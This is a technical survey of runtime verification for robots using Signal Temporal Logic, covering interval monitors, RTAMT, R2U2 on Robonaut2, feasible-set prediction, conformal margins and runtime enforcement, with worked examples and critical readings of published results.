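| Slow stretch from 1.5 s | [−0.75, 0.25] | [−0.75, 0.05] | 0.05 |
| Slow in time, at 1.0 s | [−0.75, 0.25] | [−0.25, 0.05] | 0.05 |
| Response at 1.0 s | [−0.1, 0.25] | [−0.1, 0.05] | 0.05 |
| Whole rule | [−0.1, 0.2] | [−0.1, 0.05] | 0.05 |

At 1 second, the upper end is 0.2 because the person was only 0.2 metres outside the limit half a second earlier, and no later behaviour can raise it. The lower end is −0.1 however fast the robot goes, because the person is only 0.1 metres inside the limit. The reading at 1.5 seconds lowers the upper end to 0.05, and the reading at 2 seconds settles the rule.

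The monitor can reach a verdict sooner. If the robot had still been moving at 0.4 metres per second at 1.5 seconds, it would have had no time left to begin a slow stretch. The interval would have shrunk to the single value −0.1, and the monitor would have reported a violation half a second before the horizon. If the robot had slowed to 0.2 metres per second at 1 second and held that speed, the monitor would have reported success at 1.5 seconds.

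The assumed bounds can also determine whether a rule is satisfied before the first reading. If a robot cannot exceed 0.22 metres per second, it satisfies the slow-down rule from the start, because the lower end of the interval is already 0.03. If nobody knows the bounds, the monitor can use minus and plus infinity, which would leave the bottom row of the table unchanged. A monitor with a model of how the robot moves can exclude more continuations and narrow the interval further.

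This calculation can give a wider range than possible continuations can reach when two parts of a formula depend on the same future readings, although Deshmukh and colleagues state as a lemma that the range is exact. Suppose a rulebook requires the robot to come within 0.05 metres of the dock in the next minute and also to stay at least 0.5 metres from it throughout. No run can satisfy both rules, but the calculation assumes a separate best case for each, so the monitor reports "undecided" until the robot comes too close or the minute runs out. A definite verdict is still always correct, but it may come later than necessary. Contradictions between rules therefore need a separate check before the robot starts.

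### The cost of each update

Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor gives each part of the formula a queue of intervals that covers only the times relevant to that part. When a new reading arrives, the monitor updates the predicates first, then recalculates only the larger parts whose inputs have changed. A naive monitor would store the whole trace and redo the whole calculation at every reading.

To evaluate "always" and "eventually", the monitor computes the minimum or maximum over a window that moves forward with time. It uses an algorithm by Lemire that keeps only the values that could still be the minimum or maximum. For example, to find the maximum of a window containing 3, 1 and 2, in that order, the monitor keeps the 3 and the 2. It drops the 1, which is smaller than the 2 and will leave the window first. If a 4 arrives next, the monitor drops the 3 and the 2 as well. Each value enters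 and leaves the list once, so the average work per reading does not grow with the length of the window.

A monitor can also check rules for a whole run with limited memory. If the outer "always" of the slow-down rule has no end time, the monitor can still fully evaluate the response to each instant within 1 second. At a hundred readings per second, it needs to store about a hundred recent entries for each part of the formula, plus one number that summarises everything older.

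Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on simulations, where an early verdict lets engineers stop a run and save time. The first test used an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system. The model has more than 3,000 blocks and takes 5 seconds to compute each simulated second. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of five requirements. For one limit on overshoot, 801 runs stopped early, which cut the total time by 22%, from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. The savings for three other requirements were 19%, 8% and 8%. They chose the fifth requirement so that no run could stop early, and monitoring added about 0.2% to the total time.

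The second study used CPSGrader, an automatic grader for an online course in which students program a simulated robot. Each of nine STL formulas describes a common fault. One of them, eventually[0,60] always[0,5] (bump_right or bump_left), detects a robot that keeps pressing against an obstacle for five seconds. The reduction in simulation time ranged from almost nothing to 24%, measured on between 1,451 and 1,778 traces per formula.

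The paper summarises these results more favourably than its figures support. It reports savings above 10% in a majority of cases, but only four of the nine formulas reached that level. It also says that monitoring takes less than 1% of simulation time and that the naive method takes 40 to 80 times as long. Both claims hold for seven formulas. Monitoring took about 2% of simulation time for the bumping rule and about 10% for a rule named what_hill. For what_hill, the naive method took only 13 times as long, and the monitor ran for about 25 minutes to save 6 minutes of simulation.

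A robot's monitor has to keep up with the robot. Even what_hill took only about one second of computing per run, and each run covered up to a minute of simulated driving. That is fast enough on average, but a safety monitor's slowest single update also matters, and the study does not report how long that took.

### Looking back or waiting

Engineers can avoid the undecided verdict by writing rules that refer only to the past. STL has past operators that mirror the future ones. "Once[a,b] φ" means that φ held at some time between b and a seconds ago, "historically[a,b] φ" means that it held throughout that period, and "since" mirrors "until". A past version of the slow-down rule, checked at every instant, is

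once[0.5,0.5] (d < 1.5) → v ≤ 0.25

If somebody was within 1.5 metres half a second ago, the robot must be slow now. The monitor can evaluate this rule as soon as each reading arrives. In the example, it evaluates the response to the 1-second reading at 1.5 seconds, half a second sooner than the original rule allows.

The two rules agree if the person stays near for at least half a second, but differ for shorter visits. If somebody leans in for a tenth of a second, the original rule requires half a second of slow movement, while the past version requires only a tenth. A designer may accept that difference, but it changes the rule, so somebody should approve it. The past version also gives no sign that a deadline is approaching. It reports no problem until the reading at which the robot is too fast, whereas an "undecided" verdict shows that an obligation is still open.

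Waiting preserves the meaning. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a procedure called pastification, which rewrites a rule with time limits so that a monitor can evaluate it at the end of its horizon by looking back. In their example, a request must receive a grant within 5 time units:

(req ≥ 3) → eventually[0,5] (gnt ≥ 3)

becomes

once[5,5] (req ≥ 3) → once[0,5] (gnt ≥ 3)

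The second formula checks whether a request made 5 units ago has received its grant since then. It gives the same answer as the first formula, but 5 units later, even if the grant came immediately. For the robot that was still moving at 0.4 metres per second at 1.5 seconds, a pastified monitor would report the violation at 2 seconds and the interval monitor at 1.5. Pastification is simple and always produces a single number, so it suits logging and diagnosis, but the half-second delay may matter more when a program has to act on the result.

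### After the first violation

An interval monitor becomes much less useful once a robot breaks a rule that covers a whole run. The upper end of the interval can never rise, so it stays at the worst value so far, as when the speeding vehicle's score stuck at −5. Some earlier monitors reset after a violation. Zhang and colleagues note that their own resetting monitor could separate one violation from the next but not show a violation becoming less severe.

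A causation monitor reports whether the current reading contributes to a violation. At each moment, the monitor collects the readings that make the formula false, a set called the violation epoch. If the latest reading belongs to the set, the monitor reports a violation; otherwise, it reports that the reading is irrelevant. "Causation" here means that a reading helps make the formula false. The monitor doesn't identify the physical fault behind the reading.

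In their example, a car must start decelerating within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20, but the car does not decelerate until time 30. A classic monitor reports a violation at 25 and never changes its verdict. The causation monitor reports that the violation ends at 30, when the car starts decelerating. By then, the violation epoch contains the speeds from 20 to 25 and the accelerations from 20 to 30. It excludes speeds after 25 because the car started decelerating within 5 time units of them.

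A second version gives the distance between the current reading and one that would contribute to a violation. In the example, it is −3 at time 30 and +5 at time 35. The lowest value so far equals the upper end of the classic interval, so one monitor can report both the robot's present state and its worst moment. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra detail does not significantly increase the computation needed for monitoring.

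A rolling time window is a simpler remedy. If the monitor continually checks whether the robot has obeyed the distance rule for the past 3 seconds, its score recovers 3 seconds after a violation ends. The window merges violations that are close together, but that may be good enough for a warning light.

### RTAMT: monitoring robot software

RTAMT is a software library that turns STL formulas into monitors. One of its developers, Ničković, created STL with Maler. The tool predates the 2025 account, which is a posted version of a 2023 journal article. RTAMT connects to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels. An engineer writes the formula in a text file and names the channel for each signal. The monitor reads those channels and publishes the robustness on another.

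Yamaguchi and colleagues measured its speed on a desktop with a 3.7 GHz Intel i9 processor. The slowest configuration, written in Python for readings that arrive at irregular times, took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading. At a hundred readings per second, that is 5% of one processor core. In a test of online monitors, a C++ version was roughly ten times faster than the Python version. A small robot's computer would be slower than this desktop.

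They also monitored a simulated Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. A collision rule required it to stay clear of people and obstacles, and three other rules covered its perception, planned path and steering. When they cut off the planner and supplied false waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The planner's rule failed before the collision rule, while the perception and steering rules held, so the monitors correctly identified the planner as the faulty component.

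This example covers a single injected fault, and its rules make the diagnosis look easier than it would be on a real robot. The collision and perception rules used the simulator's exact positions, which no real robot has. The perception and steering rules allowed errors to last up to 5 seconds, while the planner's rule allowed none. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot can travel 1.1 metres in 5 seconds, so a brief perception error can cause a collision without breaking the perception rule.

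RTAMT also supports a variant of STL that treats some signals as inputs, which the robot must accept as given, and others as outputs. In the slow-down example, the run in which the robot brakes one reading later has an ordinary robustness of −0.1, because the smallest change that would have satisfied the rule was for the person to stand 10 centimetres further away. If distance is an input, the score is −0.25, the amount by which the robot was too fast at 1.5 seconds. If nobody comes near, the score is infinite, which shows that the run never tested the robot's response. Treating distance as an input is a simplification, since the robot's own movement changes it, but the score is more useful to an engineer fixing the robot.

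### R2U2 and the knee of Robonaut2

R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013 as a monitor for uncrewed aircraft. It can run as software or on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Its first stage compares sensor readings with thresholds, and its second checks timed formulas over the true-or-false results. The formulas use mission-time LTL, a relative of STL that counts time in whole steps. Because the second stage doesn't receive the measured values, R2U2 gives verdicts without margins.

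R2U2 (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) runs two monitors for each formula about the future. One reports true or false as early as possible, and the other reports true, false or maybe at every step. The second monitor's steady output also shows that it is still working, since one that stays silent until it can decide looks the same as one that has crashed.

According to Rozier and Schumann, the FPGA version evaluates each formula in one tick of the system clock and adds no overhead, because its circuits run in parallel with the software they watch. They describe the existing versions as research prototypes and say nobody had extensively checked that the code matched the algorithms they had proved correct.

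Parallel circuits still take up space, which was scarce on Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Position sensors in its joints sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control system interpreted this as a dangerous force and froze the robot until staff on the ground had found the cause. The only room for a monitor was the spare capacity of an FPGA beside the knee, and R2U2 did not fit. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues redesigned its algorithms to share memory between formulas (*Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*). Adding the new version raised the use of the chip's logic from 51.2% to 79.81% and the number of memory blocks in use from 2 to 27, out of 32.

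The rule also needed a redesign. In the first version, if two position sensors differed by more than 1 radian, the one that disagreed with a third sensor, the motor's encoder, was considered faulty. Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians, so its reading could not be used to tell which position sensor was faulty. Kempa and colleagues wrote a new rule that uses the encoder's jump to mark the moment of the fault and flags whichever position sensor's reading moved at the same time.

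The new rule needed 154 instructions instead of 17, although sharing repeated parts cut this to 100. A solver confirmed that the formulas could be violated. Kempa and colleagues then played recorded faults through Robonaut2 hardware on loan from NASA, and the monitor caught the fault with no false alarms during normal operation. The test used the same kind of fault that had shaped the rule, so it doesn't show how the monitor would handle one that nobody had recorded.

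## Predicting violations in time to prevent them

A monitor can judge every reading correctly and still report a violation too late. Suppose a robot that cannot steer drives towards a person who is standing still, and its rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres away. It moves at 1.0 metre per second, its brakes take off 0.5 metres per second each second, and they start to act 0.1 seconds after the decision to brake. The distance it needs is the sum of

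- 0.5 metres, which the rule demands
- 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres, which it covers during the delay
- 1.0² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.0 metre, which it covers while braking.

Once the robot is less than 1.6 metres from the person, it can no longer avoid breaking the rule. Even if it brakes fully at 1.5 metres, it crosses the half-metre limit about 1.5 seconds later. Until then, a monitor without a model of the robot's motion, such as one that computes robust satisfaction intervals from fixed bounds on each signal, reports "undecided" because it cannot rule out a sudden stop. If the robot waits for the verdict "violated" before braking, it reaches the person at almost 0.8 metres per second.

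At speed v the robot needs 0.5 + 0.1v + v² metres, which is only 0.8 metres at half a metre per second. A warning triggered at a fixed distance therefore comes too late for a fast robot or too early for a slow one. A monitor that uses a model of the robot's dynamics can time the warning better.

### Feasible sets

*Model predictive monitoring of dynamical systems for signal temporal logic specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that uses a model of the robot's dynamics but has no access to its future commands, which may come from a human operator or a black-box controller. The monitor labels a trace "violated" if no sequence of commands can still satisfy the rule, and "feasible" if at least one can. It can therefore report a violation long before any reading breaks the rule.

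Searching through all possible command sequences at every reading would take too long, so Yu and colleagues compute feasible sets before the robot starts. There is one set for each instant and each stage of progress through the rule, and it contains every state from which the robot can still complete the rest of the rule. While the robot runs, the monitor only has to check whether the current state belongs to the set for the current instant and stage.

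The computation runs backwards from the horizon. It uses a one-step set, Pre(S), which contains every state from which some command leads into the set S:

Pre(S) = {x : f(x, u) is in S for some command u}

If k is the time and I the progress so far, the feasible set is

X(k, I) = the union, over each possible next stage I′, of H(I, I′) ∩ Pre(X(k+1, I′))

H(I, I′) contains the states that move the progress from I to I′. A state is therefore feasible if it is compatible with the rule now and some command leads to a state that is feasible at the next step.

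The first version of the method, presented in *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), did not allow the time intervals of different operators to overlap. The 2024 version allows overlaps, but not one timed operator inside another. *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) adds this nesting, which is necessary for rules such as "reach the dock and stay there".

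### A patrol rule worked backwards

One of Han and colleagues' examples is simple enough to compute by hand. A robot moves in a 12-by-12 area, and each of its two coordinates can change by at most 1 per second. Region A1 covers the points where both coordinates lie between 3 and 5, and region A2 those where both lie between 6 and 8. The rule is

eventually[0,6] A1 and eventually[0,6] always[0,2] A2

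The robot must visit A1 and begin a two-second stay in A2, both by second 6. With one reading per second, the stay must cover three consecutive readings.

The table gives the feasible positions when no stay in A2 is yet under way. Each range applies to both coordinates.

| Second | A1 already visited | A1 not yet visited |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 8 | none |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | exactly 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
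| 3 | 3 to 11 | 3 to 7, or 6 to 8 |

The left column starts with A2 at second 6 and grows by 1 in each direction for each second of travel left. In the right column, no position works at second 6 because the robot cannot be in both regions at once. At second 5 it must be in A1 and within one step of A2, which leaves only the corner (5, 5). At second 4 it must be within one step of that corner. At second 3 it can also succeed by starting its stay in A2 immediately, reaching A2's corner (6, 6) by second 5 and stepping into A1 at second 6.

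The monitor also has to track where the robot has been. Suppose the robot is at (6.5, 6.5) at second 4. If it has visited A1, it can stay where it is. If it hasn't visited A1 but was already in A2 at second 3, it can still finish its stay and reach A1 just in time. If it has only just arrived in A2 and hasn't visited A1, it can no longer satisfy the rule.

For rules without nesting, Yu and colleagues' monitor needs to store only which parts of the rule remain. For this nested rule, the monitor must also know how long the robot has stayed, so Han and colleagues store a "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each region at each relevant second. In their simulations, one robot started so far away that the monitor reported a violation at second 0, and another left the feasible set at second 4.

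A feasible state can leave no room for error. At second 5, a robot that has neither visited A1 earlier nor begun its stay in A2 can still satisfy the rule only if it is exactly at (5, 5) and then moves diagonally at full speed. A driver who doesn't know this will probably violate the rule, even though the monitor has just reported "feasible".

The alarm also comes too late to prevent the violation. By Yu and colleagues' definition, no action can satisfy the formula after an early verdict, although they say that the verdict leaves more time for corrective action. The robot can still reduce the harm, for example by hitting the limit at a lower speed, or somebody can change the plan. To prevent the violation, a program has to check where each proposed command would lead and reject any that would take the robot out of the feasible set. Command filters do this with persistently safe sets, from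 which the robot can obey its rule forever.

### Early verdicts in four simulations

Yu and colleagues tested their monitor on four models, using a desktop computer with a 3.6 GHz processor.

| Model | Numbers in the state | Time to compute the sets | Rule | Violation reported at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | 1 | 1 minute | Reach 20–25 °C within 8 minutes, and stay there from minute 10 to 15 | Minutes 4 and 10 |
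| Robot with acceleration commands | 4 | 55 minutes | Visit three regions between 5 and 20 seconds | 9.5 and 13.5 seconds |
| Wheeled robot that steers | 3 | 3.3 hours | Avoid obstacles, visit one of two regions by 4 seconds, and stay in a third from 5 to 7.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Spacecraft nearing a target | 4 | 2.1 hours | Stay within a cone and come close at low speed within 30 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

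The heated room's equations confirm that the verdict at minute 4 is a useful early warning. With the heater fully on, a room at 10.5 °C at minute 4 only just reaches 20 °C by minute 8, so a colder room can no longer satisfy the rule. The verdict at minute 10 is more doubtful. The heater can hold any temperature in the comfortable range, so the exact feasible set at that minute is the range itself. A room outside it has already broken the rule, and a monitor without a model would report that too.

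The monitor can also detect success early, when the system reaches a state from which every possible command satisfies the rest of the rule. If the room is between 21.3 and 23.9 °C at minute 14, no heater setting can take it out of range in the last minute.

Exact sets are rarely available for more complicated dynamics. Yu and colleagues computed them only for the robot with acceleration commands. For the other three, they used approximations from inside, which leave out some feasible states and can therefore cause false alarms. An approximation from outside would include some infeasible states and could miss a real violation, so they recommend the inside version for safety-critical systems. Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false or missed alarms, but the proof assumes exact sets, and their implementation approximates them on a grid.

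### The cost of more dimensions and nesting

Checking the current state is quick, but computing the sets can take too much time and memory. A grid with 100 points along each dimension has 10,000 points for a state with two numbers and 100 million for a state with four. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸ points. Computation time also depends on factors other than the number of dimensions. In the four simulations, the steering robot took longest, although its state has only three numbers.

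Without nesting, the amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the rule but exponentially with the number of "until" and "eventually" operators active at once. With nesting, Han and colleagues put the worst case at 2^(nT) combinations of past results, where n is the number of regions or predicates and T is the number of time steps. For the patrol rule that is 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. If the monitor took ten readings a second, the exponent would rise from 16 to 160. The calculation by hand needed only two facts about the past, so few of those combinations differ in a way that matters, and merging equivalent ones could greatly reduce the computation.

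Han and colleagues' version also leaves out some common rules. It allows "not" only inside conditions on a single instant, and it has no "or" between timed formulas. The slow-down rule needs such an "or", because its "if" is shorthand for one. Their monitor already stores the results that an "or" would combine, so adding it looks feasible, but the number of combinations would remain a problem.

If the sets take too long to compute, a neural network can learn to imitate the calculation. Cairoli and colleagues run a slow but reliable checker on many example states before the robot starts, then train a network to predict its results. The network is fast enough to use while the robot moves, and a statistical test identifies predictions too unreliable to accept. This reduces computing time, but the checker still needs a model or simulator.

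### When the model is wrong

The 1.6 metres in the first example assumed perfect knowledge of the brakes, the speed and the distance. Suppose instead that the brakes may deliver only 0.4 metres per second squared, the true speed may exceed the reading by 0.05 metres per second, and the true distance may fall short of the reading by 0.05 metres. The robot must then begin braking at a measured distance of

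0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.05 + 1.05² / (2 × 0.4) ≈ 2.03 metres

The extra 0.43 metres allows for uncertainty. At a measured distance of 1.6 metres, the robot may travel at only about 0.83 metres per second, compared with 1.0 if there were no uncertainty. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the brakes, so measuring them better would restore more speed than a better distance sensor would.

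For longer rules, an engineer can bound the disturbance, which is the difference between the predicted and actual next state. If the model can misplace the robot by up to 1 centimetre every tenth of a second, a prediction 2.1 seconds ahead can be wrong by up to 21 centimetres. The monitor can allow for this by tightening the rule, requiring a predicted distance of at least 0.71 metres at that moment instead of 0.5.

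This tightening can make an achievable task look impossible. Suppose a docking rule requires the robot to come within 5 centimetres of a point. With the same error, the tightened target shrinks to nothing after half a second of prediction, although a real robot would measure its position again and correct its course. The feasible-set calculation can account for those corrections. At each step, a state counts as feasible if a single command leads into the next set under every disturbance within the bound. The robot chooses a new command after each disturbance, so the errors needn't add up.

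All of this depends on the bound being true. If a wet floor limits braking to 0.3 metres per second squared, even 2.03 metres is too little. A larger bound would cover the wet floor, but the robot would then be just as cautious on dry floors.

### Predicting people on a construction site

A person's movement is harder to bound than a robot's braking. If the person in the first example walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover 2.1 metres while it stops, so the robot needs 3.7 metres of clearance instead of 1.6. The person can also keep walking after the robot has stopped, so a robot that cannot retreat cannot guarantee the half-metre distance. It can still guarantee that it will be moving slowly or stationary when somebody comes near.

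If a monitor assumes that people might do anything within their physical limits, it will raise many alarms, so some systems predict each person's likely path instead. In *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*, Pramanik, Choi and colleagues (2024) simulated a small wheeled robot delivering window materials in an unfinished apartment with animated workers. A neural network detects a worker in the camera image, and a depth sensor provides the worker's position. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a simple model of motion, predicts the worker's next six positions. A monitor then computes the robustness of the STL rules over the predicted path, with a safe distance of 1.25 metres. If the result is negative, the robot stops and turns away. If a worker approaches head-on, the robot stops and abandons the delivery.

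The robot drove to five destinations and met one, two or three workers on the way. It completed 13 of the 15 runs. Meeting more workers slowed it down. For example, the trip to one bedroom took 28 seconds with one worker but 108 with three. Pramanik and colleagues attribute the two failures to frequent violations of the rules, and say that basic collision avoidance is not enough.

They also conclude that the robot avoided collisions, because the lowest robustness of the distance rule was positive in every run, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.04. But the typical error in the predicted positions was between 0.20 and 0.27 metres. An error that large can easily change whether the rule was satisfied, so the positive values do not show that workers stayed 1.25 metres away. Even with such an error, about a metre would remain before contact, so the claim that the robot avoided collisions is more plausible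 than the claim that it kept the required distance.

The program runs a second check when a worker is close or the monitor's verdict is inconclusive. It computes the set of positions that the robot and the worker could each reach over the next six steps, with a probability for each region. The overlap between the two sets gives a probability of collision. In one encounter, this probability rose from 0.9% at the first step to 96.8% at the sixth. Running the check only at close range cut its total computing time by 57% to 68%.

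The percentages depend on the spread of starting positions, which Pramanik and colleagues set by hand, and on their choice to model the worker as 1.79 metres wide. The percentages can help the robot recognise a growing danger, but 96.8% does not mean that 968 of 1,000 such encounters would end in a collision.

On average, detecting a worker took 0.22 seconds, locating them 0.30, running the STL monitor 0.002 and running the second check 0.03. If the steps run one after another, they take about 0.55 seconds in total. With that delay instead of 0.1 seconds, the robot in the first example would need 2.05 metres rather than 1.6.

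### A margin from past errors

The construction-site monitor lacked a principled threshold for predicted robustness. Conformal prediction sets one using the same predictor's errors on earlier runs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to STL monitors that predict how a trace will continue.

The method needs a calibration set, a collection of complete runs that played no part in training the predictor. For each run, the engineer computes

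error = predicted robustness − true robustness

A positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. Suppose there are 19 runs and the engineer wants 90% coverage. The margin is then the 18th smallest error, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 0.12, the monitor subtracts 0.12 from every new prediction. A predicted robustness of 0.20 becomes a lower bound of 0.08, and the robot may continue. A prediction of 0.05 becomes −0.07, so the monitor raises an alarm.

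If the new run comes from the same conditions as the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked by size. So the probability that it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error is at least 18 in 20. This holds for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, although a poor predictor produces a large margin and many alarms. A finite margin requires at least 99 calibration runs for 99% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

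*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) puts calibrated bounds around the predicted path and finds the lowest robustness of any path within them. A negative value triggers a safety override. This method shows where a violation could occur, but it can be more cautious than calibrating the robustness directly because the worst path within the bounds may be very unlikely.

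Coverage is an average over all runs, so 90% coverage could mean 100% in empty corridors and 50% in crowded ones, if a fifth of the runs are crowded. The guarantee also applies to only one prediction per run. If the monitor makes ten predictions during a run, each with 99% coverage, the chance that all ten bounds hold may be as low as 90%.

### When the robot's response changes the data

The method makes no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution, but Cairoli and colleagues point out that the data must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* therefore overstates the case when it says that the method makes no assumptions about the data distribution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who learn STL rules from data, say in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under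 Covariate Shift* that real settings often violate exchangeability.

A monitor that can stop the robot is also likely to violate the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose the engineer recorded the calibration runs with the monitor switched off, so the robot always kept going. Once the monitor is on, the robot brakes at some of the riskiest moments, and people respond to the braking. Some stop and wait, while others step in front of the robot because they think it has seen them. The calibration runs include none of these reactions, so the prediction errors measured in them are a poor guide to how wrong the predictor will be with the monitor on.

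One remedy is to enlarge the margin. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives a lower bound on the true robustness that allows for a limited difference between calibration and use. For example, if the probability of any event can change by at most 5 percentage points, the engineer must calibrate for 95% to guarantee 90%. With 19 runs, the margin becomes the largest error instead of the 18th smallest. If the probability can change by 10 points, no finite margin guarantees 90%. The engineer also has to know how large the change can be, which is difficult before seeing how people react.

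Wang and colleagues instead use limited data from the new setting to estimate how much more or less common each kind of run has become, and weight the calibration errors accordingly. This helps if crowded corridors were rare in the old data and are common now. It can't help with a reaction that never occurred in the old data, because there is no error to weight.

The most direct remedy is to record new calibration runs with the monitor switched on and a predictor that accounts for its braking. But if those runs lead to a larger margin, the monitor will brake earlier and people may react differently again. The engineer therefore has to stop adjusting the margin eventually and test it on fresh runs in which the monitor behaves as it will in use.

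## What it means to enforce a rule

Acting on a monitor's warning is the job of an enforcer, a program that turns an output that may break a rule into one that satisfies it. Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, define what a correct enforcer for STL must do. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.) Their enforcer receives a signal x, releases a signal E(x), and must meet three requirements:

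- Soundness: E(x) satisfies the rule, whatever x is.
- Transparency: if x already satisfies the rule, then E(x) = x.
- Minimal modification: if x breaks the rule, E(x) is the signal closest to x among all signals of the same length that satisfy the rule.

The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any instant, as in Fainekos and Pappas's definition of the margin. The smallest correction is therefore as large as the true margin by which x broke the rule.

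This distance allows unnecessary changes. If a speed exceeds its limit by 10 at one instant, the enforcer has to change it by 10 there. It can also change the speed at other instants by up to 10 without increasing the distance, as long as the result still satisfies the rule. Strict limits cause a smaller problem. If a current of 12 must be below 10, no permitted value is closest, because 9.99 is closer than 9.9 and 9.999 is closer still. In practice, a program has to aim for a value slightly below the limit.

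### Acting before the signal is complete

The three requirements compare complete signals, but an enforcer on a moving robot has to release each value as it arrives. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) includes this constraint in its definition as two conditions. "Instantaneity" requires the enforcer to respond to every incoming event immediately, and "monotonicity" allows it to add to the output it has released but never revise it.

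A rule such as "always (v ≤ 30)" causes no difficulty. Each instant stands alone, so the enforcer can cut every speed above 30 to exactly 30 and meet all the requirements. "Eventually" and "until" are harder because a later value may still satisfy them. Su and colleagues use this rule for a vehicle approaching a red light:

(v ≤ 30) until[5,10] (v = 0)

The speed must reach 0 at some moment between 5 and 10 seconds and stay at or below 30 until then. The paper gives no unit, so take kilometres per hour. Two drives are identical up to second 7:

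| Second | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 20 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| Drive B | 20 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Drive B satisfies the rule, so transparency requires the enforcer to release the 2 at second 7 unchanged. Drive A never reaches 0, and the closest signal that satisfies the rule has 0 in place of that 2. At second 7 the enforcer has received the same speeds in both drives, so it must release the same value. If it releases 2, it will have to make a change of at least 12 later in drive A, and if it releases 0, it alters drive B unnecessarily.

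Therefore, no enforcer that acts at once can meet both transparency and minimal modification for this rule. An enforcer can still be sound by waiting until second 10 and forcing a stop if none has happened.

### From a formula to a correction

Su and colleagues' enforcer works in three steps. It first encodes the signal as timed events. An event occurs at the start, at the two ends of the rule's interval, and whenever a predicate becomes true or false. Each event records the time and which predicates are true.

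The events then go to a timed transducer, a machine with a clock and a finite number of stages. Each event can move it to another stage and produces an instruction, either to leave the value alone or to make a particular predicate true. For the stopping rule, the transducer enforces only the speed limit before second 5. From second 5 on, it also accepts a stop, and once a stop has come it leaves everything alone. If no stop has come by second 10, its instruction is to make v = 0.

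The last step is an optimisation that finds the new value by making the smallest change that carries out the instruction without changing whether the other predicates are true. If the predicates are linear, this is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly. For a single speed, the answer is the nearest permitted number.

Suppose drive A also began with a faulty jump to 34 that lasted half a second. The enforcer would process these events:

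| Time (s) | Speed in | Reason for the event | Instruction | Speed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | Signal starts | Leave alone | 28 |
| 2.0 | 34 | Speed limit broken | Make v ≤ 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 28 | Speed limit met again | Leave alone | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | Interval opens | Leave alone | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | Interval closes | Make v = 0 | 0 |

The first correction must last until the event at 2.5 seconds, although the published algorithm shows a change only at the moment of the event. The table omits second 7 because a speed of 2 changes neither predicate. The encoding keeps truth values but discards margins, so the transducer cannot detect that the vehicle nearly stopped. The enforcer therefore makes a change of 25 when 2 would have been enough.

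Su and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that the enforcer meets all three requirements. Their argument for minimal modification shows only that each individual edit is the smallest that follows the instruction. This is useful but weaker than their own definition, which requires the closest complete signal. The argument also assumes that the optimisation has a solution.

They tested a Python prototype on the stopping rule, a rule for battery charging, and a rule that applies the stopping condition to the wheels and the motor control together. Enforcement took at most 0.339 milliseconds on signals with up to 20 violation points. The time grew only roughly linearly with the number of violations, although the paper describes the growth as linear. For the stopping rule, it fell from 0.196 milliseconds at 14 violations to 0.142 at 20. The signal with 20 violations had fewer events, 24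 against 28, and the number of events seems to predict the time better.

The method accepts only formulas without nested timed operators. "And" and "or" can join several such formulas, but each extra one multiplies the number of stages by four. The ban on nesting excludes the slow-down rule and the rule about staying at the dock for five seconds. The handover rule qualifies, but if nobody has pulled on the cup by second 30, the transducer outputs an instruction to make the pulling force at least 2 newtons, even though that force comes from a person.

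### A corrected speed the vehicle cannot reach

The same problem affects signals that the robot does control. Nothing in the encoding, the transducer or the optimisation describes how the vehicle moves. The optimisation's conditions concern only the predicates at one instant and do not limit how far the new value may be from the previous one. Su and colleagues count it as an advantage that the enforcer needs no reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can get to. Omitting this analysis makes the method fast and general, but the vehicle may be unable to reach a corrected speed.

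In drive A, the enforcer changes the speed from 25 to 0 kilometres per hour at second 10. If the vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs almost 0.9 seconds to stop. If the edited signal is a speed command, the command signal satisfies the formula, but the vehicle stops at about second 10.9 and misses its deadline. If the edited signal is the measured speed, the correction changes only the record. Soundness holds in both cases because it concerns the signal the enforcer releases.

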